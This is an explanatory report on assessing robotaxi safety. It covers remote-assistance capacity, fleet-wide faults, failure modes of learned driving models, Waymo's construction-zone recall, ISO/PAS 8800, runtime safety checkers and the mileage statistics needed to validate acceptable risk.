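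Queues for assistance can cause far longer delays than the network does. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. If each assistant handles a request in 30 seconds, together they can answer 140 a minute. Suppose a blackout raises demand to 150 a minute, about 7% more than they can handle. After half an hour, 300 requests will be waiting, and the next car will wait more than two minutes.

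Hiring more staff would help, and so would avoiding unnecessary requests. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask less often. Smith says the order of replies also matters. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so answering a blocked car first would not have freed it. An assessor needs figures for all of this, but every company refused to tell Markey's office how often its cars ask for help.

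Several companies design their cars to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by the side of the road, if they lose their connection to remote assistance altogether. This is reasonable for one car in a dead spot, but if an earthquake or a power cut takes down the mobile network, every car that needs advice loses it at the same time, possibly on streets with no free space at the kerb. The developer should therefore test what happens when a whole district loses its connection.

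### Faults that the whole fleet shares

Averages can hide whether failures are scattered or simultaneous. Imagine 4,000 robotaxis, each with a one in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day. If the failures are independent, about four cars stall each day, and a tow truck can deal with them. If instead all 4,000 cars stall together on one day in 1,000, the average is still four a day, but on that day stalled cars block streets across the city. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman making the same point about the blackout: "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." An assessor should ask for an estimate of the fleet's worst day as well as its average.

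A shared fault can come from an outside event such as a blackout, from a service that every car depends on, or from the software. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a recall after several incidents in which Waymo's cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Every car that runs the same software is likely to make the same mistake at the same closure.

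Shared software also makes repairs fast, since one update can correct every car, but a bad update would spread just as fast. A sensible operator installs new software on a few cars first, monitors them and keeps the old version ready. An update can also fail to fix the fault. NHTSA is examining whether this happened with Waymo's school-bus recall, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

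### Passengers and doors

A taxi driver picks a safe place to stop, looks in the mirror and tells the passenger to wait if a bicycle is passing. In a robotaxi, software or support-centre staff have to do this. A cyclist at 15 mph covers nearly 7 metres in a second, so a passenger who opens a door without looking leaves the cyclist almost no time to react. The car's sensors may well have detected the bicycle, in which case the car could warn the passenger or hold the door shut for a moment.

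The car must not trap anyone inside, because it may be on fire or in rising water. Waymo tells riders whose car cannot proceed to stay seated with their belts on, but lets them get out if they think it best. Support staff contact them, and riders can also call through the screen or the app. The advice is sensible for a car stuck in traffic but less so for one stopped in a fast lane, where staying and leaving are both dangerous. A widespread outage could also overload the support line when many riders need it.

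Before it moves off, the car also needs to detect who is inside and whether its doors are shut. Smith mentions a Waymo car that failed to detect a stowaway in its trunk. An assessor should add such cases to the hazard list, along with a coat caught in a door and an unconscious passenger.

### Cyberattack as a route to physical harm

An intruder who can influence a vehicle's steering or braking can injure people, as well as steal data or interrupt a service as in most computer systems. One who reaches the operator's central systems might affect many vehicles at once. Driverless cars have more connections to protect than ordinary ones because they rely on remote assistance, map changes and frequent software updates.

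Some safety functions increase the harm an intruder could do. For example, a command that lets an operator park its whole fleet before a storm would also let an intruder block a city's streets. Operators need such commands, so they have to control who can send them and make sure each car still looks for a safe place to stop when it receives one.

Limits inside the vehicle help even when outer defences fail. If the car limits remote driving to 10 mph, a hijacked car has about a fortieth of the kinetic energy it would have at 65 mph. The limit is of little use if the intruder can change it remotely, so the assessor should check which parts of the vehicle can override it and who can update those parts.

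## How learned driving models fail

After listing the hazards, an assessor has to find out what could make the software cause them. Engineers usually can't point to a faulty line of code in a learned model. The model picks up regularities from its training data, some of which hold only in that data. For example, if every roadworks site in the data has the same warning sign, the model may learn to react to the sign rather than the blocked lane.

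Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, tested seven learned driving models in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, on 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains a familiar scene and the other contains one of 17 kinds of altered scene, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. On the altered routes, the models' success rate fell by an average of 22.8% of its value on the familiar routes. The success rate of SimLingo, the vision-language-action model mentioned earlier, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. The researchers also adapted a rule-based program with perfect information about its surroundings to the altered scenes. It succeeded 95% of the time, so the routes were not impossible.

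These are research models tested in a simulator of limited realism, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about a commercial robotaxi. How the models failed is more useful to an assessor.

### Where the failures arise

Perception software can miss an object or misclassify it, usually because the training data contained few objects like it. When Gerstenecker and colleagues blocked the lane with large, unfamiliar obstacles, the four best models scored between 11 and 23 out of 100. One of them, TransFuser++, scored in this range even though its lidar data clearly showed the obstacle. An assessor can check the logs for lidar or radar returns that match nothing on the object list, and for objects whose class keeps changing between cycles. Developers usually respond by adding training examples and a separate detector for occupied space, which only has to detect that something is in the lane,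 without identifying it.

Prediction software fails when people do things that are rare in the training data. In one scene, SimLingo and another model, PlanT 2.0, had more collisions when an ordinary car took the right of way instead of the familiar emergency vehicle, apparently because they had learned that only emergency vehicles do this. Prediction errors are comparatively easy to find, since the log shows where the other car went a few seconds later. The assessor should look for confident predictions that turned out wrong and for late, hard braking. Developers usually make the planner allow for several possible movements, including unlikely ones, but a car that allows for too many may be unable to cross a busy junction.

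A planner with the wrong priorities chooses bad actions even when the system perceives the scene correctly. For example, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but planned to drive on at full speed. Planners have to balance collision risk, traffic rules, comfort and progress, and they can get this balance wrong when these factors combine in a way that hasn't been tested. Engineers can recognize this kind of failure by a correct object list followed by a bad action. They can change the priorities or impose firm limits, but they then need to repeat the old tests, because a change that fixes one scene may cause a failure in another.

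Maps become outdated when the road changes after the survey. The car may then follow a lane that no longer exists or take a closed ramp. An assessor would notice that several cars' sensor readings differ from the map at the same place. Operators can collect closure notices from road authorities, share one car's observations with the rest of the fleet, and give the sensors precedence over the map. However, the map is the better source when snow covers a stop line.

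Some inputs are so unlike the training data that the model's output is close to arbitrary. One scene in the simulator tests had a wall across the road, in most versions printed with a photograph of a road. The four best models had scored around 100 on the familiar routes, but all scored zero here. SimLingo planned its path along the road in the picture. Its plan would have looked normal, so an assessor can't rely on odd behaviour as a warning.

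*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists signals that an operator can monitor without knowing the right answer. They include a shift in the model's internal features away from those it produced on reference data, falling confidence, and alarms from separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs. When such a signal appears, the car can slow down, and engineers can add the scene to the training data. Any of these signals may miss an unfamiliar scene that closely resembles a familiar one, such as the printed wall.

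### The construction-zone recall

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, as Parks notes in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone. Five similar incidents followed on 19 April. The closures were planned in advance, so Waymo could in principle have kept its cars away from them. Its Field Safety Committee began reviewing the incidents on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had better ways to learn of and respond to closures.

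On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a lane closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. Waymo's Safety Board considered the matter on 1 June and asked for more information. A week later it decided to recall all 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Parks counts this as the sixth recall of Waymo's fleet.

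NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, names two causes. A car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might wrongly prioritise avoiding other freeway hazards. For Phoenix, Waymo mentions only the failure to recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area, it joins the two causes with "and/or" and doesn't say which applied to which car or what the other hazards were.

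The distinction matters because the two causes can produce the same movement. Suppose a truck is approaching fast from behind, and the planner gives staying in the lane a penalty of 8 and crossing the cones a penalty of 5 (both numbers are invented). The car crosses the cones even though its perception software has recognised all of them. If the software had missed the cones, crossing would have no penalty, and the car would also cross. Better recognition alone would fix neither case, because crossing would still have the lower penalty. It would be enough only if the penalty for crossing were above 8. A witness on the freeway could not tell the cases apart, so an assessor should ask the company for the logs and the cause of each of the 13 incidents.

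Waymo began installing new software on 16 June. The software recognizes construction zones better, ranks them more appropriately against other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures and enabled remote assistants to do more for a car that has entered a zone. The remedy therefore covers perception, planning and out-of-date road information. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and every car had the software by 29 June. Most of these details became public only in the updated filing of 2 July. In the 17 June version, which NHTSA also published, Waymo promised little more than "software improvements" and additional protocols.

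The remedy may create new risks. A car that slows whenever it might be in a construction zone will sometimes slow on an open freeway, where another vehicle may hit it. A planner that gives more weight to cones may also brake in front of a truck it would previously have avoided. The filing contains no test results on either risk, and an assessor should ask for them.

### End-to-end and vision-language-action models

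An end-to-end model may have no object list that an investigator could check for the cones. Some produce one as a side output, but the planned path may not depend on it. As described above, TransFuser++ drove at a vehicle it had detected. In other scenes, it misjudged the orientation of a badly parked car but still sometimes steered around it. A good object list from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it drives well.

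The written explanations of vision-language-action models may not help either. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that in some designs the model produces both the text and the path from the same visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the paths planned by four models depend on their written reasoning. The researchers let each model write its reasoning about a recorded scene, edited that text (changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", for example), and had the model produce a new path from the same images. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning, to exclude changes caused by wording alone. They also blanked the cameras to see how far the path would move without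 any view of the road.

In Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, the most effective text edit moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres, compared with 3.28 metres for blanking the cameras. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, mostly reacted more when the researchers deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler than when they changed its meaning.

Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction stated in a model's text with the side on which its path ended when the text was not edited. For Alpamayo-1.5, the two matched in 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. This count may be slightly too low, since a bend in the road could hide a small nudge within a lane. For AutoVLA, they matched in 187 of 202 scenes. Yet editing AutoVLA's text had little effect on its path, so the text described the action well without doing much to cause it. The text and path probably match because both follow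 the driving instruction that the model receives as input. An assessor who finds that explanations match actions still doesn't know whether the explanations influenced those actions.

The same researchers digitally erased the object cited in a model's explanation as the reason, such as a stopped truck. The models' new explanations no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging, but their new paths did not always match the manoeuvres in those explanations.

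A language model's hallucinations can also affect how the vehicle drives. On simulated routes where pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo often described a car or cyclist that did not exist and planned to follow it. It collided in 87% of these cases.

Instructions are another weak point. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) tested two language-guided models, LMDrive and BEVDriver, repeatedly on the same CARLA routes with the same weather, traffic density and random seed, changing only the wording of the navigation instructions. The scores below, out of a maximum of 100, combine the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

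| Instruction | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, full track | BEVDriver, full track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Reworded | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Vague | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| With typing errors or odd formatting | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

The misleading instructions produced by far the lowest scores on the short routes. Most of the loss came from unfinished routes rather than extra violations. A car that obeys an order to turn right when the route goes left will leave the route and lose points, however safely it drives. Vague instructions, which produced the lowest scores on the full track, have a similar problem, because "make a turn up ahead" does not tell the car which way to turn.

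Rewording and typing errors are a fairer test, since the meaning stays the same. They lowered LMDrive's score by about 15 points on the short routes, but on the full track it did better with them than with the original instructions. The effect of wording seems erratic, so a developer can't establish robustness by trying a few phrases. *Language2Drive* (2026), another simulator benchmark, likewise finds that driving well and following individual instructions don't show that a model can be controlled reliably through language. Yu and colleagues offer safety-case patterns for the separate argument that a car refuses dangerous instructions.

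When Gerstenecker and colleagues put textures such as snow and stickers on stop signs, three of the four best models were unaffected. SimLingo's stopping violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as a violation. An assessor should therefore look at what happened in the failed runs before treating the failure rate as a measure of danger.

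### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of data and models

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 give little guidance on judging software whose behaviour is learned from data. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI components in production vehicles. It leaves hazard analysis to the existing standards. It also sets few detailed requirements for the model, because applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. For each project, the developer has to argue, with evidence, that the AI component is safe enough. ISO already lists the document as due for revision.

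The developer derives requirements for the training and test data from the component's safety requirements and the operational design domain (ODD). Abbaspour and colleagues list the properties that such data should have: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. The developer then designs the dataset, collects and labels the data, and checks whether the dataset meets its written requirements (verification) and suits the intended use (validation). The developer also needs to maintain the dataset after release because roads and traffic change.

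Suppose a car must recognise a line of cones from 120 metres away, by day and by night, and the developer has 10,000 labelled images of cones. If nearly all of them show cones close up or in daylight, the dataset is incomplete. If the images are video frames and the developer splits them at random, almost identical frames will end up in both the training data and the test data. The test data is then not independent, and the model can pass the test by memorising frames. If all 10,000 images come from 50 construction sites, they are closer to 50 independent examples, and an assessor should ask how the model performs at sites that are not in the training data.

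ISO/PAS 8800 covers tests of the trained model, both alone and in the integrated system, the choice of metrics and thresholds, and the analysis of errors that the tests reveal. It also covers the tools used for training and the period after release, when the developer should collect field data, periodically re-evaluate the safety argument, and validate and approve the model again after retraining. Revalidation is sensible because training a model on more cones may change how it responds to pedestrians. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that weaknesses discovered in operation should also feed into the safety requirements. By that reasoning, the Bay Area incidents should have led to new requirements for the data as well as new software.

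*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for its AI components, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians. The paper argues that no such breakdown exists for level 3 systems. An end-to-end model makes the problem worse because it may have no separate perception component to which such a target could apply.

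### Independent checkers and rule-based limits

A runtime checker is a separate program that can check a learned planner's output even when nobody can follow what happens inside the model. It compares the planner's proposed path with fixed rules many times a second, and substitutes braking or a simpler path if the proposed path breaks one. This works with any architecture that outputs a path. The rules can also be simple enough for engineers to examine in full, unlike a large neural network.

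Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is the best-known set of such rules. For a car that follows another in the same lane, it requires a gap of at least

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the following car's speed, *u* is the speed of the car in front, and *t* is the response time. The formula assumes that the following car accelerates at up to *a* during the response time and then brakes at *b* or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than *c*. In other words, the gap must cover the difference between the two stopping distances in the worst case that these assumptions allow.

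When both cars are travelling at 65 mph, with a response time of half a second and *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *c* = 8 m/s², the gap is about 75 metres. If the developer assumes that its car will always brake at 6 m/s² or harder, the gap shrinks to 37 metres. The guarantee depends on these assumed numbers, so an assessor should ask whether they hold on a wet road with worn tyres. Very cautious numbers also cause problems, because other drivers will keep moving into a 75-metre gap and the robotaxi will keep braking to restore it.

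*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compares these rules with three other models of how a driver responds to danger on a motorway. It objects that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety treats the response as all or nothing, whereas a defensive driver slows gently before an emergency develops. The paper's own model includes this anticipation and agreed best with real traffic data. The comparison was not independent, since the paper was testing its own proposal, but the objection is sound. The Santa Monica crash raised the same issue, since approaching more slowly might have mattered more than braking faster.

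A checker also needs data about what is on the road. If it uses the same object list as the planner, both will miss any pedestrian the list omits. A separate check on the raw lidar data could have detected the printed wall, but it might also stop the car for spray or a plastic bag. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) points out that when a monitor gets only intermittent data, its forecasts quickly become so uncertain that they are overly conservative. But a checker can't delay action until the data are certain. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that it has to step in before the safety margin runs out, allowing for delays in sensing, computing and braking.

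Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms across a fleet. Suppose a checker makes ten checks a second and wrongly intervenes once in a million checks. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would then have 1,440 unnecessary interventions a day, some of them on freeways. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore judges a monitor by how much it reduces availability as well as by how much it improves safety, and an assessor should ask for both figures.

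Finally, fixed rules cover only the dangers that somebody wrote down. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety mainly requires cars to keep a safe distance from other road users. A Waymo car that drove between the cones into a closed lane could have obeyed it throughout, as long as no workers or vehicles were near. A rule against crossing a line of cones would have helped only if the checker recognised the cones. It would also need exceptions, such as when a police officer waves traffic through a gap or the only other option is a crash. The checker would then have to weigh one hazard against another, as the planner does.

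## Setting an acceptable level of risk and the mileage that would prove it

Better training data, independent checkers and a narrower operational design domain (ODD) leave some risk. Before the main tests begin, the developer has to choose an acceptance criterion, the rule for deciding whether that risk is acceptable. The developer then turns the criterion into a validation target, such as a number of miles the vehicle must drive without a certain kind of crash. Waymo (2025) says that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready for the road.

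### What each criterion permits

| Criterion | Requirement | What it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Fewer injuries and deaths than human drivers cause | New kinds of crash, if the total falls |
| GAMAB (French for "overall at least as good") | At least as safe overall as a comparable existing system | A system no better than a poor predecessor |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Any further safety measure would cost grossly more than its benefit | A system worse than human drivers, if improving it would cost too much |
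| Competent and careful human driver | Drives at least as safely as such a person would | Crashes that such a person could not have avoided |

The first three are among the principles in ISO 21448, and the fourth comes from vehicle regulation.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace positive risk balance to a German ethics commission, which wrote in 2017 that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving. It is hard to choose which human drivers to use for the comparison. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. A new robotaxi also has safety equipment that the average car lacks. If automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes and the driving software causes a few extra ones, the robotaxi may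 still be safer than the average car, even though the same vehicle would be safer with a human driver. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

The public may also want automated vehicles to be more than slightly safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study which found that people might tolerate automated vehicles that were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were about a hundred times as safe. Risk varies by at least a factor of four or five between road types in Pennsylvania, so a vehicle could appear that much safer simply because the benchmark was poorly chosen.

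GAMAB becomes stricter as the technology improves, because a new robotaxi may have to match the best one already in service instead of the average driver. ALARP has no fixed benchmark, so a robotaxi that is ten times safer than human drivers can still be unacceptable if the developer has left out a cheap and effective safety measure.

The careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding. However, crash statistics don't give a separate crash rate for careful drivers. UN guidance, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers either compare their system with a model of a reference driver or set standards for the system's behaviour, without presuming that either approach is better. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) mentions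 a reference model that Waymo uses, a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Such a model responds only once a conflict is visible, so it can't show whether the car should have approached more slowly, for example in the Santa Monica crash.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes a method for setting standards of behaviour. Expert assessors ride with human drivers and judge how well they drive, and researchers derive acceptable ranges from those judgements. So far researchers have tried this only for the distance between cars on highways, and they would have to repeat it for many other situations and national driving cultures.

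HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2023), a report for the British transport department, advises against a single numerical threshold. The report would instead let manufacturers choose among these principles and argue the case for each system and place. This flexibility is reasonable while the technology is changing, but it also lets a manufacturer pick the criterion its vehicle passes most easily.

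### A robotaxi that passes one test and fails others

Suppose human drivers and a robotaxi fleet cause the following numbers of serious injuries per 100 million miles on the same roads. The figures are invented.

| People injured | Human drivers | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 80 | 35 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

Six of the robotaxi's 25 injuries to pedestrians and cyclists happened because it misread a red light in clear weather and drove through.

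The total is 40% lower, so the robotaxi has a positive risk balance. It also satisfies GAMAB if the existing system is human driving, but not if the existing system is a rival robotaxi service in the same city that causes only 45 injuries. Suppose a second check on traffic lights would prevent five of the injuries and cost $1 million over those miles. At $200,000 for each serious injury prevented, the cost is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the robotaxi fails ALARP until the developer adds the check. It also fails the careful-driver test, because a careful driver doesn't run a plainly visible red light.

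None of the four criteria, as usually stated, directly forbids the 25% rise in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists. Forbidding it would require a separate rule against shifting risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen note that a 2020 European Commission report on ethics recommended such a rule, under which no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if total risk falls.

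### Risk in one situation and over all driving

A risk limit can apply to a single kind of situation or to all driving. Op den Camp and de Gelder connect the two by calculating the risk of each scenario from its frequency, the chance of a crash and the likely severity, then adding up the results for the whole operational design domain (ODD).

Suppose that in every million miles, a robotaxi encounters a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle 200 times and follows another car 50,000 times. One in 10,000 of the pedestrian encounters causes a serious injury, compared with one in 10 million of the car-following episodes. Each pedestrian encounter is therefore 1,000 times as dangerous, but because these encounters are 250 times rarer, they cause only four times as many serious injuries per million miles (0.02 against 0.005).

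Assessors who look only at single hazards can miss a high total risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that carmakers usually reduce the risk of each hazard until it is acceptable and then consider the vehicle safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the risks. If a vehicle model has 500 independent hazards, and each kills someone once in 10 billion miles on average, together they kill someone every 20 million miles, several times as often as human drivers do. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, recommends adding up the risks for this reason.

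In practice, the sum of the risks is never complete. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can currently combine all the risks from such different sources into one number. An assessor should therefore want limits on particular situations as well as on the total.

### How many miles without a death?

The most direct way to test the total is to drive and count deaths. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the probability of no deaths in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This probability falls to 5% when *rn* = −ln 0.05, which is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the probability of at least one death in *n* miles would be more than 95%. After *n* miles without a death, 3/*n* is therefore the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate.

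The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND. American drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driving system would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's project, which became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

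Distance is less of an obstacle now. At four million miles a week, Waymo's pace in February 2026, a fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. Driving that far without a death is harder. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have a 5% chance of none, so the test rarely passes a system that is no safer than they are. But a fleet twice as safe would still pass only 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time. The count includes deaths that the robotaxi did nothing to cause, such as when a speeding driver hits it from behind.

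A developer can allow for one death by planning a longer test, of about 435 million miles, but it has to decide this in advance. If it plans for 275 million miles, has a death and then extends the test until the results are good enough, it gives an unsafe system a second chance to pass by luck. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a test of this kind once it has started.

The required mileage also depends on the human death rate used as the benchmark. It falls to 250 million miles with NHTSA's more recent figure of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. It doubles on roads where human drivers cause half as many deaths per mile as the national average.

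### Showing a modest improvement

Showing that a system is somewhat better than human drivers takes far more driving, because the test has to tell two similar rates apart. Let *r*₀ be the human rate and *r*₁ the lower rate that the developer expects. Kalra and Paddock calculate the distance as

*n* = *r*₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(*r*₀ − *r*₁))²

The first number in the brackets sets the confidence at 95%. The second sets an 80% chance that a system that really is better will pass. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the miles required. For a 20% improvement in the death rate, the formula gives 11 billion miles, which would take more than 50 years at four million miles a week. For a 5% improvement, it gives 215 billion miles.

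More frequent outcomes need much less driving:

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A large fleet can drive 161 million miles in under a year, so injuries and crashes provide the first useful statistics. However, Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that a quarter of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported among human drivers. If a robotaxi company reports every scrape, its cars will look worse than they are unless the human benchmark is adjusted for unreported crashes and injuries.

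A low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate. Most injuries happen in fairly ordinary crashes, but Koopman and Widen point out that a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe ones with no earlier change in the injury count.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) repeats some of RAND's calculations with Bayesian methods, which combine test results with an initial belief about the system. The mileage needed to support claims about death rates is still prohibitively high in all of its examples.

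### What a software update does to old miles

The calculation assumes that *r* stays the same throughout the test. A software update may change it, in which case the miles before and after the update come from two different systems. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test driving supports a claim about reliability only for the software version tested, and every version needs some road testing of its own.

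Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and gets new software every seven weeks. Each version covers 28 million miles. Even if nobody dies, the upper bound on the death rate from that version's miles alone is 3 ÷ 28 million, or about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. The company may have driven a billion miles in total, but it can count the miles from older versions only if it has reason to think the new version is no worse.

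Most updates change only part of the software, and engineers test them before release, so throwing away all the old evidence would often be wasteful. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work out how much of it should still count. In their example, a vehicle has driven through the winter without a failure and must now be assessed for summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, and 80% confident that the vehicle fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios in either season. The method then gives the least favourable result across all sets of initial beliefs that fit these statements.

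In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones. More winter driving helps less and less, because it doesn't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse. The paper covers only changes in driving conditions and leaves software updates for future work. The 90% would be harder to justify for an update. Weather records can show that summer has less rain and darkness, but no similar record shows that a retrained model makes fewer mistakes.

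*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) recommends collecting new evidence for the claims that a change affects. For example, if an update changes how the planner weighs traffic cones against other hazards, the company can keep its brake hardware test results but should repeat its tests of sudden braking and lane changes. The company can reuse much less of its earlier evidence after retraining an end-to-end model.

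Old records are useful only if they are detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can intervene when it shouldn't or fail to intervene when it should. If the log records only that the monitor was wrong four times, the assessor doesn't know how many errors of each kind there were. They find that even an assessor who tries to be cautious with such data can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

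### Cheaper ways to validate residual risk

Betschinske and colleagues looked for ways to validate a system with less driving without lowering the standard. Their example, from ISO 21448, is an emergency braking system that must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The required distance without an event is −ln(*α*)/*A*, where *A* is the acceptable rate and *α* is the accepted probability that a system just at the limit passes by luck. With *α* at 5%, this is the same rule of 3 as before, with the same assumption that events are independent and occur at a constant rate. They then reviewed ten ways to shorten the distance, rating each on whether its effect is measurable, what could invalidate the result, what is missing before anyone can use it, and how much the tester must know about the system's internals.

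One of the better-developed methods uses the fact that most false braking hurts nobody. Suppose the acceptable rate is one injury per million miles, which requires a test of 3 million miles. Suppose also that another vehicle is close behind in 20% of cases of false braking, that its driver fails to avoid a collision in 25% of those, and that 40% of the collisions injure someone. Only 2% of false braking then causes an injury, so the acceptable rate of false braking is one case every 20,000 miles. The required test falls to 60,000 miles, but the vehicle must complete it without any false braking. These percentages are invented, and in a real assessment the entire reduction in mileage depends on them. They may also change with the system, for example if a driverless car brakes harder or for longer than the cars in the old data.

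The other methods have more serious drawbacks:

- **Counting precursors.** Engineers count the false collision warnings inside the software, which are more frequent than false braking, and estimate how many of them lead to braking. An estimate from an older system may not hold for the new one.
- **Extrapolating from near misses.** Statistical models of extreme values estimate the crash rate from how close the vehicle comes to crashing. In some studies this needed far less driving, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness.
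- **Using redundancy.** If two independent channels each miss one object in 1,000, both miss the same object only once in a million, and a thousand objects are much easier to test than a million. This fails if the same mud or the same gap in the training data affects both channels.
- **Accepting less confidence.** Going from 95% to 63% confidence cuts the distance by two thirds, but a system just at the limit would then pass 37% of the time. ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe a confidence level, so an assessor should always ask which one the developer used.

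The review gives no overall figure for the savings, and its ratings are, by its own account, the researchers' judgement. It also concentrates on emergency brakes, which have a much simpler task than a robotaxi. It concludes that none of the methods, including simulation, is both widely accepted and fully worked out, and that none can fully replace road testing. Simulations may also not be realistic enough. Continental, a car-parts supplier, funded the work and would presumably have preferred a more convenient answer, which makes this conclusion more credible.

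### Should average crash rates decide?

Philip Koopman accepts positive risk balance as a minimum but objects to using it as the only test. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that automated vehicles replace all human drivers and American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every one of the 10,000 is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Hardly anyone would accept this result, even though far fewer people die. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that people also care who gets hurt and whether the crash was easy to avoid.

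Koopman calls such patterns risk hot spots and wants a vehicle to meet several separate requirements. Besides a positive risk balance, these include driving defensively, obeying the rules of the road, having no unresolved defects that would justify a recall, and not shifting risk onto any identifiable group. A good result on one requirement can't make up for failing another. American regulators already work partly this way. Koopman and Widen observe that NHTSA acts on specific defects and has not historically considered whether a vehicle is safer overall. Waymo therefore had to recall its cars over problems with flooded roads and construction zones, regardless of its average crash rate.

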